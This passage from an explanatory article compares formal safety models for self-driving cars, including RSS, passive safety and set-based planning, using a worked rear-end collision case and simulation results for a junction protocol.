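For a city whose smallest block has 40 such points, the theorem covers at most 38 cars in total, however large the network is. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is conservative. They ran 100 simulations on each of three maps with more cars than the bound allows, and saw no collisions or deadlocks. After 250 time steps, an average of 77 per cent of the cars had reached their destinations on the straight-road map, 36 per cent on the grid of small city blocks and 43 per cent on the grid of large ones. New cars kept entering, so many of the remaining cars may still have been on their way.

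The assumptions are much stronger than those of RSS. Every car must follow the protocol and share its intentions and waiting count without errors. Every junction has traffic lights, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The model also excludes human drivers, who cannot transmit a waiting count, and any harm they cause.

### A driver hits a stationary ego vehicle from behind

Suppose the ego vehicle is stopped in its lane when another car hits it from behind. Whether this violates the ego vehicle's specification depends on the model and, for RSS and set-based planning, also on how the ego vehicle came to be there. In the table, the other car starts at 20 m/s.

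| What the ego vehicle did before the impact | RSS | Passive safety | Set-based planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited in a queue, with plenty of clear road behind it | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Braked from 20 m/s to a stop at 10 m/s², with the other car 25 m behind | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| Crept out from the hard shoulder 25 m ahead of the other car, and stopped | Violation | No violation | Violation |

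Under passive safety, the answer is the same each time because the requirement applies only while the ego vehicle is moving. An investigator could determine the answer from the wheel speed at impact.

RSS requires a record of the preceding seconds. In the queue, the driver behind had room to brake, so he had the duty to do so. In the second case, the gap of 25 m was less than the safe distance of 34 m, and the ego vehicle then braked harder than the 8 m/s² that the driver behind has to allow for. That driver may also be responsible if he failed to brake when the gap became unsafe. In the third case, the ego vehicle kept moving sideways when it had a duty to stop doing so.

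In set-based planning, blame for a collision depends on whether the other driver acted legally. Pek and Althoff write that the vehicle "would not be accountable" if somebody crashes into a tailback, because that driver has broken traffic rules. Hard braking doesn't change this, since they assume that other vehicles keep a safe distance and can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle. With equal braking, a driver 25 m behind at 20 m/s has more than a second to react. The verdict on hard braking would change if the engineers added a rule against braking hard without a reason. When the ego vehicle creeps out, the other driver is driving legally along his lane, so the plan fails the check if the check includes cars approaching from behind. Pek and Althoff leave these cars out of their printed algorithm for simplicity but explain that it can include them.

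The car that crept out would also violate passive friendly safety. It left the other driver 25 m to stop, but a driver at 20 m/s who takes a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 70 m.
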